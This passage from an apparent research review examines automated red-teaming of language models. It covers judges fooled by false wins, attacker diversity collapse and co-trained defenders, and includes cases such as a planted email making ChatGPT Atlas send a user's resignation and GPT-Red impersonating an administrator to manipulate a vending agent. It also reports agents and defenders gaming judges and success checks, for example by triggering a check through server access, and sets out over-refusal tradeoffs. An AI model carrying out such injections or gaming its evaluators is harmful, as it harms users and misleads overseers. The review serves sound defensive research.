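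Early rewards can push the attacker in that direction. In the last row of the table, 98% of the attacks that earn reward at the start are false wins. If these share a feature that the attacker can easily reproduce, training will probably reinforce it before the attacker has seen many real successes. Methods that help an attacker learn from rare successes would also amplify rare false wins.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this change in a judge's error rate using school maths problems rather than attacks. A small model wrote solutions, and a larger one judged them without seeing the right answers. In one pairing, the judge accepted 27% of wrong solutions before training and 86% late in the run. The share of test problems that the small model solved fell from 33% to 25%. The error rate of a stronger judge from the same family rose from 16% to 47%.

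Wang also trained the models with the correct answers as the reward. A somewhat larger model then improved by 5.4 percentage points, which it hadn't done with a judge. The smallest model showed no clear improvement even with correct rewards, so the judge can't be the only reason for its lack of progress.

### A second judge

The simplest safeguard against false successes is to score the finished attacks with a judge that was not used to compute the reward. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* describes such a test with GPT-4o as the judge, and reports that human ratings agreed substantially with the automatic scores. Beutel and colleagues used the same moderation classifier to reward their simplest jailbreak attacker and to grade it, so its 96% success rate had no independent check.

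A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the worked example, requiring agreement between two judges that each err independently 5% of the time would cut the share of recorded successes that are false from 31% to about 2%. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the share would fall only to about 18%.

Judges seem to share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Lee and colleagues found that of the 30 harmful responses Jev confidently passed, one other classifier missed 15 and another missed 16. If errors were independent, the first of these classifiers would have missed about three. In a later sample, Jev confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two much more capable models,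 each caught only one of them. These examples are all missed harm, and judges may not share false alarms to the same degree. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that for some kinds of request, judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

The reward also must not include the second judge's score. An attacker rewarded by both judges can learn to exploit the mistakes they share, and no independent score is then left for comparison.

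Even the choice of judge for a final test can greatly change the result. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, found only 26% of the real successes in one set of responses. Mu's figures for the same method and set imply at least 74%. Mu used the same underlying language model for nearly all the methods, which may explain the difference. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates rest on measurements too weak to support them.

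### Deterministic checks

A fixed rule can check whether an email was sent or a file was deleted, and fluent writing won't affect the result. But the rule can confirm that the event happened without showing that the attack caused it in the intended way.

In *RECEIPT* (2026), an AI agent looked for flaws that would let an attacker run code in another person's web browser. When the agent judged its own success, 45% of its reported finds were real. A rule that checked whether the code had run in a browser lowered this to 9%, because the agent often used its access to the server to trigger the check directly. Resetting the application before each test raised the figure to 19%, limiting what the agent could do raised it to 44%, and making it act strictly as an outside attacker raised it to 100%. The rule helped only after the researchers had blocked the other ways of satisfying it. The numbers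 were small, with only five real finds when the agent judged itself.

Deterministic checks work better for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. No simple rule can determine whether a long answer would help someone make a weapon, and a rule that looks for certain phrases may count a refusal that quotes them as a success.

### Human review of samples

Human reviewers can notice kinds of false success that no rule covers. By reviewing 100 randomly chosen successes from the worked example, they can estimate what share are false to within about nine percentage points. They should take the sample late in training, because an early one can't reveal scoring mistakes that the attacker learns to trigger later. They also need to review some apparent failures to find successes that the judge missed.

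If one kind of false win makes up 1% of the successes, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of missing it. A judge tuned on a small sample can also look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set of 54.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses, and the two agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance. No response that Jev had confidently passed was labelled harmful by both people. Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether technical instructions would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't have to judge this, because a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail.

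### Which results hold up

Results on completeness are firmest where software or people confirmed the outcome. These include Slingshot's 67% success rate and RL-Hammer's results on InjecAgent, where success depended on what the target did with its tools. Nasr and colleagues' results against RPO and Circuit Breakers also qualify because the researchers checked them manually, although a classifier's score was part of the reward.

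RL-Hammer's jailbreak results are less certain because they depend on a classifier to judge success. If that classifier counted a fixed 5% of failed attacks as successes, the reported 99% against GPT-4o would correspond to a true rate of 98.9%, so such errors would barely change the result. But the attacker might have learned to trigger the classifier's errors, in which case the true rate could be much lower, and the high score alone can't rule this out.

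The results of Mohammedalamen and colleagues are even weaker evidence of harm, because an answer mainly had to resemble a reference text. They are better evidence that requests got past Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A test system can record directly whether a classifier blocked an exchange, so that part of a result doesn't depend on a judge unless the classifier was down.

False wins can distort measurements of how quickly an attacker beats a safeguard. If the score starts to climb because the attacker has found a flaw in the judge, the safeguard seems to fail sooner than it did. An attacker that settles for false wins may also stop looking for real ones, so the safeguard seems to last longer than it would have if the judge had been better. Slingshot's quick early rise avoids most of this problem because software checked each outcome during training. The sudden jump against Data Sentinel is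 also fairly reliable because of the manual checks.

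## Why trained attackers settle on a few kinds of attack

A trained attacker can succeed nearly every time by repeating almost the same attack, so a thousand successes may come from a single weakness in the target. The reward causes this tendency, and researchers have tried several ways to correct it.

### Why repetition pays

The attacker's average reward, J = Σ π(a) R(a), is a weighted average of the rewards for individual attacks, so no mixture of attacks has a higher average reward than the best attack alone. Suppose one attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 55%. Using each half the time gives an average success rate of 57.5%, while using only the better one gives 60%. The attacker therefore gets more reward by dropping the weaker attack, even though a developer would want to know about it.

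If two attacks work equally well, every mixture of them gets the same average reward, so chance can decide which one the attacker settles on. The attacker gets feedback only on attacks it writes, so if it happens to write one more often early in training, that one is reinforced more and becomes even more common. Once the other attack's probability is close to zero, it almost never appears in a batch, so training is unlikely to bring it back.

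An attacker can reach a high success rate without settling on a few kinds of attack. If training removed only the attacks that fail, the attacker would always succeed and would still write its successful attacks in the same proportions as before.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the attacker maximises J − β KL(π, π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the policy that does this best:

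π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β)

The formula multiplies each attack's original probability by a factor that grows with the attack's average reward. The table shows the result for an attacker that starts with a 2% success rate, if each of its attacks either always works or never does. The last column instead uses the two imperfect attacks from the earlier example and shows how much more common the better one becomes relative to the other.

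| β | Success rate | Relative gain of the 60% attack over the 55% attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 0.25 | 53% | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 1.6 times |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 148 times |

A strong penalty keeps attacks varied but leaves the attacker weak. A very weak penalty hardly improves on the success rate at β = 0.1, but an attack with a five-point advantage then replaces the alternative almost entirely. Under the formula, an attacker can be both successful and varied if the penalty is between these extremes.

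Real attackers seldom do so well, probably because training doesn't reach this ideal policy. The algorithm estimates each update from the attacks the attacker currently writes, so the attacker can lose a kind of attack that the ideal policy would keep.

### The Gopher chatbot

Perez and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022. They attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, using another copy of Gopher to write opening questions for a conversation. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on labelled conversations, classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or not.

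Before it was trained, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from the chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had worked, then continued with reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty to keep it from collapsing onto a single question. With the weakest of the three penalties they tried, the chatbot gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker had settled on variations of one hypothetical question.

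With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied as a set written by paid human attackers, and about as good at drawing offensive replies. Of the main approaches, the untrained model produced the most varied questions, and the weakly penalised attacker drew offensive replies most often.

An attacker with a 40% success rate needs only about 46,000 questions to get as many offensive replies as the untrained model got from 500,000. But a developer looking for a variety of faults would probably learn more from the untrained model's successes. People and models also seem to have found partly different faults, since about 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the trained attackers' questions and 2.3% of the untrained model's.

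*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller models. The share of offensive replies rose from 1.67% before training to 68.91% after, and 83% of the trained attacker's lines contained the same sexual word.

In this case, the narrowing began before reinforcement learning. Srivastava and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on questions that a model wrote after seeing earlier successes, and the word already appeared frequently in those questions. Fine-tuning alone brought the attacker to 42%. They fine-tuned another attacker on questions written without such examples. It stayed almost as varied as the untrained model, but reinforcement learning raised its success rate only from 3.71% to 4.15%. Reinforcement learning apparently amplified a pattern already present in the more successful attacker.

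The judge read each question together with the reply, so the sexual word may have raised the score by itself. Some of the 68.91% could therefore be false positives.

### Rewarding novelty

To encourage more varied attacks, curiosity-driven red-teaming (Hong et al., 2024) gives the attacker extra reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning. To compare meanings, a program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then measures the cosine distance between two embeddings, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

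Beutel and colleagues tried this method as a comparison for their own. The average cosine distance between attacks was 0.08, up from 0.02 with plain reinforcement learning but well below the untrained model's 0.24. The success rate fell from 96% to 69%. The 69% is an average of three runs with a margin of 42 points either way, so the method was also unstable. Despite their better score for variety, the attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

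*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same method never succeeded against two small safety-trained models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 2 7B. When attacks very rarely succeed, an attacker can earn the novelty reward on every attempt but almost never the success reward, which may teach it to write varied but useless attacks. However, both groups were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers would.

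Attackers can also game a reward for variety. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text easily made an attack count as different, so they penalised length. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer's attackers also gamed their variety rewards.

### Separating goals from attacks

In Beutel and colleagues' method, a language model first produces a long, varied list of goals or converts existing data into goals. The attacker then learns to pursue whichever goal it is given. It also gets a higher reward when its attack is similar to an example written for that goal. Most of these examples are ineffective, but they differ from each other, which should keep the attacks varied.

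In the fullest version of their method, Beutel and colleagues have the attacker make several attempts at one goal. They show it its earlier attempts and reward it for making each new attack different from them. Two attacks that use the same trick can have very different embeddings if their goals differ, so they remove the part of each embedding that varies with the goal and compare the rest, which they treat as a measure of style.

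The table gives their jailbreak results. A moderation classifier decided which attacks succeeded, and higher numbers mean more variety.

| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% ± 5 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% ± 42 |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% ± 5 |
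| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% ± 9 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% ± 13 |

The version with the style reward succeeded 17 percentage points less often than plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks were roughly ten times as varied in style. The drop in success is smaller for an attacker who needs only one success per goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts, the plain attacker and the attackers trained to make several attempts all reached 100%.

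However, these attackers learned to satisfy the classifier and mostly ignore their goals, so varied goals did not produce equally varied harmful answers. Further tests suggested that the example attacks increased variety more than the question about the goal did.

The method worked better for prompt injections, where an attack succeeded only if it achieved its goal. With the style reward, overall variety was 0.20 and the success rate was 35%, compared with 0.23 and 2% for the untrained model. Beutel and colleagues had no single judge for all injections, so they couldn't train a plain attacker to show how much the variety reduced success.

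### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different training objective. The attacker learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0.60 and 0.55, it would write the two attacks 52% and 48% of the time, whereas an attacker that maximises reward would drop the weaker one. Training reduces the quantity

(ln(Z π(a) / R(a)))²

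where Z is a constant that the program learns along the way. The quantity is zero when π(a) = R(a)/Z, which is exactly proportional sampling.

In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward combines how harmful the target's replies are with how probable the attack was under the starting model. The resulting policy closely resembles the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The main difference is in the training, which uses stored old attacks as well as new ones, so a kind of attack can stay in training even after the attacker has almost stopped writing it.

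GFlowNet training alone wasn't enough against safety-trained targets. One setting controls how strongly the attacker prefers high rewards, and Lee and colleagues struggled to find a value that made attacks both successful and varied. Against Gemma 2B, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded only 11.57% of the time. The researchers then collected the successful attacks from the whole training run and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, weighting every attack equally. This raised the success rate to 85.16%.

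Plain reinforcement learning succeeded more often on that target, at 98.45%, but its attacker had converged on practically a single attack. When Lee and colleagues tried the attacks on ten other models, that attacker failed completely on nine and succeeded 91% of the time on the tenth. The GFlowNet attacker with imitation scored 13 points lower on the original target, but its attacks succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten other models. It also took less time to train. Against Llama 2 7B, its two stages together took under two days, while plain reinforcement learning took more than five.

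A narrow attack sometimes works on other models too. The repetitive attacker that Srivastava and colleagues trained scored 74% and 45% against two other chatbots. Such an attack may exploit a weakness that many models share or one specific to a single model, and a tester can't tell which from its success rate on the original target.

### Retraining the target

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers could still be repetitive even when their attacks were fairly far apart by the usual measure, the distance between embeddings. Many of the attacks asked, in different words, how to find out where someone lives. The researchers therefore also used a classifier to sort the attacks into categories of harm and measured how often two attacks fell into different categories.

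Active Attacks stops successful attacks from continuing to earn reward. At intervals, it trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, resets the attacker to its starting point and runs the search again. The attacks from all rounds go into a common pool, and a final attacker is trained to imitate them. The variety of attacks rose from round to round and levelled off after five rounds.

The comparison used two copies of the target, one trained to refuse attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet method and the other trained to refuse attacks from Active Attacks. Each method then attacked the copy trained against the other method. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time and the ordinary method 0.07%. This suggests that Active Attacks found most of the attacks the ordinary method found, plus many that it missed. The extra training of the target added about 6% to the running time.

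Active Attacks did not appear to lower the success rate. In one comparison, it succeeded in 87.35% of attempts and the ordinary method in 82.03%. But the paper gives the same 87.35% for a test that seems to use a different judge, so one of the two 87.35% figures may be a copying error.

### Variety after 24 updates

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reported that attacks become less varied when the attacker and its target train in alternation. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect and tracked it during training. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks, and the target learned from those attacks after every second attacker update.

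After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals that it hadn't trained on. Tava took the average cosine distance between attacks on the same goal and divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. The result, called Attack Diversity Retention, is 1 if the average distance is unchanged and 0.75 if it has fallen by a quarter.

After 24 attacker updates, the spread of attacks in the three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of goals on which the first attack beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, the spread first grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value and the lasting decline came later, so a developer who checked only the first few updates would have seen no narrowing.

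Part of the decline occurred because the trained attackers wrote longer attacks, which tend to have closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the three figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing interim results, which can make the decline look more certain than it is.

Attack Diversity Retention measures how much of their spread an attacker's attacks keep, so it can be the same for an attacker that relies on one main method and one that relies on four. Two runs both had a retention of 0.63. At the end of the first, automated labels put 79% of the successful attacks in one family, in which the attacker presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the second, the largest family had 32% and three others had between 17% and 30% each.

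### Where the narrowing starts

A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a defender that learned during training with one that stayed fixed. After 12 attacker updates, diversity retention was 0.891 with the learning defender and 0.496 with the fixed one. After 24 updates, the figures were 0.552 and 0.519. Updating the defender appears to delay the loss of diversity but not prevent it.

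The size of the delay is uncertain because each condition had only one run. In the three earlier runs, which also had a learning defender, retention after 12 updates was between 0.70 and 0.76, so 0.891 looks unusually high. The two new runs had identical settings before the defender's first update, yet their retention differed by 0.16 at that stage. A third run, in which the attacker learned in smaller steps, kept more variety (0.705 after 24 updates), but its attacks were less successful.

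Tava considers six possible causes and favours an explanation based on the reward. Some attacks work better than others, and the successful attacks in a batch are more alike than the batch as a whole. Because the reward depends only on success, each update should make attacks like the successful ones more common and so narrow the range of attacks in the next batch.

The records fit this account. Successful attacks had a smaller spread than the full batch in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. In the newer runs, their spread was 70% to 93% of the batch's. Just removing failures would therefore reduce variety, but by less than the roughly 45% that the attackers with normal-sized steps eventually lost. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks.

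Late in the run with the learning defender, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded about 62% of the time and the others about 52%, a small gap similar to the one in the example of the 60% and 55% attacks. An attack that works half the time exposes a serious weakness in the defender, but it is below average in such a batch, and a group-relative update makes below-average attacks less likely.

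Tava did not test the explanation by changing the reward, or measure whether the updates made particular successful attacks more probable. In the earlier runs, the families of attack that did well at one update showed little tendency to become more common at the next, which is weak evidence against a simple version of the explanation. No human checked the judge's decisions either. If the judge favoured certain attacks, the attacker may have narrowed partly towards attacks it wrongly counted as successes.

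### One weakness found many times

A trained attacker can succeed nearly every time against a safeguard with one weakness or one with 50, so a high success rate doesn't show how many weaknesses a safeguard has. The plain attacker that beat Gemma 2B in 98% of attempts would produce about a thousand successes from 1,024 attacks, but the attacks were almost identical, so they would reveal little more than one weakness. An attacker who wants a single harmful answer has no reason to look for others.

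An attacker's lack of variety doesn't show that the safeguard has few weaknesses. A successful attacker has to be repetitive if only one kind of attack works, but Tava's attackers became repetitive while other kinds still worked about half the time.

Testers who want to count weaknesses can train several attackers separately, since Tava's runs ended with different mixtures of attack. They also need more than one measure of variety. Embedding distance did not show that requests for home addresses were being repeated, and a count of harm categories would not show that an attacker was using the same trick in every category. Even with both measures, the number of weaknesses found is only a minimum.

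### Does closing the weakness restore safety?

If an attacker relies on one weakness, a model trained to refuse its attacks can still fail against other kinds. Lee and colleagues tested this with copies of Gemma 2B, each trained to refuse one method's attacks. The copy trained on the varied GFlowNet attacks resisted the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning, but the copies trained on the other methods' attacks still failed against the GFlowNet attacks.

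Yun and colleagues report a similar pattern across four small targets. Without extra training, the targets withstood about 40% of the attacks from all the methods in the study. This rose to 81% after training on attacks from plain reinforcement learning, 91% after training on GFlowNet attacks, and 99.7% after training on attacks from Active Attacks. Narrow attacks are evidently useful as training material, but they leave weaknesses that a more varied attacker can find.

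These attacks were less useful for training other models. Yun and colleagues took attacks found against one small target and used them to train nine other models. On six of the nine, attacks from plain reinforcement learning gave less protection than attacks from an untrained model that had seen a few examples, although they had given much more on the original target (88% against 49%). The attacker trained by plain reinforcement learning was repetitive and had probably found a weakness specific to that target.

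Retraining the defender may not fix the weakness the attacker found. In Tava's run with the learning defender, attacks that resembled earlier successes kept their advantage after the defender had trained on successful attacks. By the last few updates, the defender preferred the desired answer in all the training examples Tava checked, yet the current attacks still succeeded between 57% and 65% of the time. Each defender update was small, so heavier training might have worked better.

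Even the 99.7% does not guarantee safety, because the attackers in that test had not trained against the finished target. At the start of each new round of Active Attacks, the target had already learned to refuse every attack found so far, but for several rounds a fresh attacker still found new kinds. Variety levelled off after five rounds, perhaps because the target had few weaknesses left or because this attacker could not find the rest.

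## What changes when the safeguard is trained in response

A developer can retrain the safeguard on successful attacks and then let the attacker train again. Researchers call it co-training when both sides keep learning from each other, in turns or at the same time. In most of these studies, the defender is the target itself, a chatbot or agent trained to resist attacks. OpenAI cites one exception, DuoGuard, in which the defender is a safety classifier.

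### Two sides with opposite rewards

In the simplest version, whatever one side gains the other loses. The attacker writes an input a, the defender writes an answer y, and a judge gives the pair a score r(a, y) from −1 to 1, with higher scores for safer and more useful answers. The aim of training is

min_A max_D E[r(a, y)]

where E is the average, A is the attacker's policy, which pushes the average down, and D is the defender's policy, which pushes it up.

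AdvGRPO, the system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trains the attacker and defender in turns, switching every ten steps. It freezes one model while the other trains, so the model in training has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker first trains alone, because the defender dominated when both models started from scratch. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new attacks, and neither model learns when the defender always wins.

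*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model is both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers that attack. It reasons before writing in each role, but only the final text passes to the other role.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third player, an evaluator that judges the exchanges and learns from them. The attacker, defender and evaluator take turns being updated, and a majority vote of several other models helps set the evaluator's training labels. An evaluator that keeps learning may be harder to fool than a fixed one, but its scores from different rounds are not strictly comparable.

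### A reward for answering

A defender that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so a reward for harmlessness alone could easily teach it to refuse everything. LLM-LAT, an existing defence that Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested for comparison, almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model. But the model also went from answering 92.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, to answering 0.4%.

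AdvGRPO mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and rewards relevant, detailed answers to them. It also gives the defender no reward when the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the answer come from a non-Latin script, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the judge's scoring.

In Self-RedTeam, half of the original requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses one. The defender gains a set amount of reward if its answer is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It also gains or loses a second amount depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. If both amounts are 1, a defender that makes no mistakes averages 2, one that refuses everything averages 1, and one that complies with everything averages 0. The defender therefore scores higher by telling harmful requests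 from harmless ones than by refusing everything.

TriPlay-RL gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. This encourages the defender to offer something useful even when the request is an attack, but also to take some risks. If the judge will rate an answer safe and helpful with probability q, and unsafe otherwise, the average reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing whenever q is above one-half. For questions about weapons, a developer would presumably want a larger penalty for unsafe answers.

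### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Two policies are in a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that in an equilibrium of this game, the defender's answer to any input scores at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero, because it is safe but unhelpful.

The defender can always get an average score of zero by refusing everything, so its average in equilibrium can't be lower. If some input gave the defender a score below zero, the attacker could push the average below zero by sending only that input. The attacker would therefore gain by changing its policy, so the two policies would not be in equilibrium.

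This guarantee is strong because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. But it applies only to the judge's score, so a harmful answer that the judge rates as safe doesn't violate it. If the defender's answers are partly random, the guarantee applies to their average score, so good answers could make up for an occasional harmful one. The argument also holds only if the attacker can switch to any input, and a real attacker model may never write some of them.

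Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an equilibrium is harder still. Their training also gives only the attacker a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, so it isn't exactly the game in the theorem. Reward curves that level off don't prove that training has reached an equilibrium. AdvGRPO's levelled off after about 500 steps, which could mean that neither side had anything left to gain, or that the attacker was stuck on a few kinds of attack that the defender had learned to refuse. A tester could find out by freezing the defender and checking whether an attacker can do better with more training.

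### Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models on 26,000 requests, with the safety classifier WildGuard as the judge. The table shows results, before and after training, on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The refusal columns are calculated from the share of harmless requests that each model answered.

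| Target | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 0.8% → 3.4% | 12.8% → 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 0.8% → 2.1% | 5.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 4.4% → 3.7% |
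| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 1.6% → 6.4% | 7.6% → 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 0.8% → 19.4% | 1.2% → 8.0% |

For the four models that already had safety training, attack success rates fell by between a third and two-thirds. Needless refusals fell slightly on XSTest but rose on WildJailbreak, where the harmless requests look more like attacks. The model without safety training improved the most, but it then refused nearly one in five of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

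Some of this improvement would have come from any safety training. For comparison, the researchers also trained the 14B model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. It learned to resist nearly all of those attacks, but 50.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded, compared with 37.2% after co-training. On HarmBench the figures were 8.4% and 6.4%. The two versions were practically tied on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Training against a live attacker therefore seems to have helped on some benchmarks but not all, and the co-trained model refused harmless requests slightly more often (3.1% against 1.2% on WildJailbreak).

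The researchers also tested attack methods that adapt to the finished model. PAIR, which rewrites a failed attack and tries again, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14B model, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, still succeeded in most attempts. Its success rate fell from 76% to 66% against the 14B model, from 88% to 80% against the 7B model and from 88% to 62% against the 3B model. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it helped so little against longer conversations.

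### AdvGRPO and TriPlay-RL

*Learning to Attack and Defend* used AdvGRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B as a defender, once against a 7B attacker and once against a 14B attacker. The table compares the results with those of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, an earlier method that also trains a separate attacker and defender.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
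|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 6.4% |

The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer, but it refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 0.8% before training. AdvGame's defender stopped the most attacks but refused nearly one in five of the harmless XSTest questions. None of these methods entirely avoided the tradeoff between stopping attacks and answering harmless requests, although AdvGRPO with the smaller attacker left refusals on XSTest unchanged.

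The rows for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper, whose figures for Self-RedTeam differ from those in the Self-RedTeam paper. The Self-RedTeam paper reports that its 7B model refused 4.0% of the harmless XSTest questions and that 22.2% of the DAN attacks succeeded against it, while the AdvGame paper reports 17.2% and 36.6%. The AdvGame figures may come from an earlier version of Self-RedTeam. Results also vary between runs of the same method. Over three runs of AdvGRPO, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. When the attacker didn't train alone first, the average rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points.

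Tan and colleagues also report large gains with TriPlay-RL, though mostly on other tests and with newer models. After ten rounds of training, the attack success rate against Qwen3 14B fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, a broad set of safety tests, and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. Their attacker's success rate also rose over 16 rounds, from about 22% to 68%, but this was against a standard copy of Qwen3 8B rather than a co-trained defender.

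Tan and colleagues tested whether the defender was still useful for coding, science, mathematics and following instructions. The 14B model's scores changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that it kept its general ability. But these tests don't measure needless refusals, so a model could score just as well and still refuse to answer a harmless question about household chemicals.

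### The attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

Co-training in these studies mostly concerns jailbreaks of fairly small models. OpenAI has applied a similar approach to prompt injections against its own products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that targets Atlas, OpenAI's browser with an agent that can click, type and use the user's logged-in accounts.

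OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and let it try draft attacks on a simulated copy of the agent before committing to one. After each draft, the attacker saw everything the agent had done and the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

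OpenAI then retrained the agent, concentrating on attacks that still beat it, and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The post gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it shows that OpenAI adopted the method but not how well it worked. In the post, OpenAI also writes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

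### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did on the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. All the results were reported by OpenAI itself.

In a training scenario, GPT-Red can usually change one thing the defender reads, such as an email, a search result or a file. It tests drafts on the defender and then submits one final attack. If the attack breaks the rules of the scenario, GPT-Red gets no reward. Meanwhile, the defender learns both to resist the attack and to finish the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing to work.

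GPT-Red trained against many defenders at once. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With nine defenders, it learned to look for the weaknesses of each, and an attack that beat one often failed against another. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI found that defenders became more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test draft attacks.

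OpenAI copied the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and tested GPT-Red on them, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Part of that gap comes from the chance to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no training as an attacker, roughly matched the human result when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts. OpenAI also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

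GPT-Red also attacked a working system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent called Vendy. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red disguised the attack as a message from a trusted administrator. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested.

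In another test, GPT-Red tried to extract private data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. It did about as well as an untrained GPT-5.5 on the easy ones but kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stopped.

### What still gets past GPT-5.6

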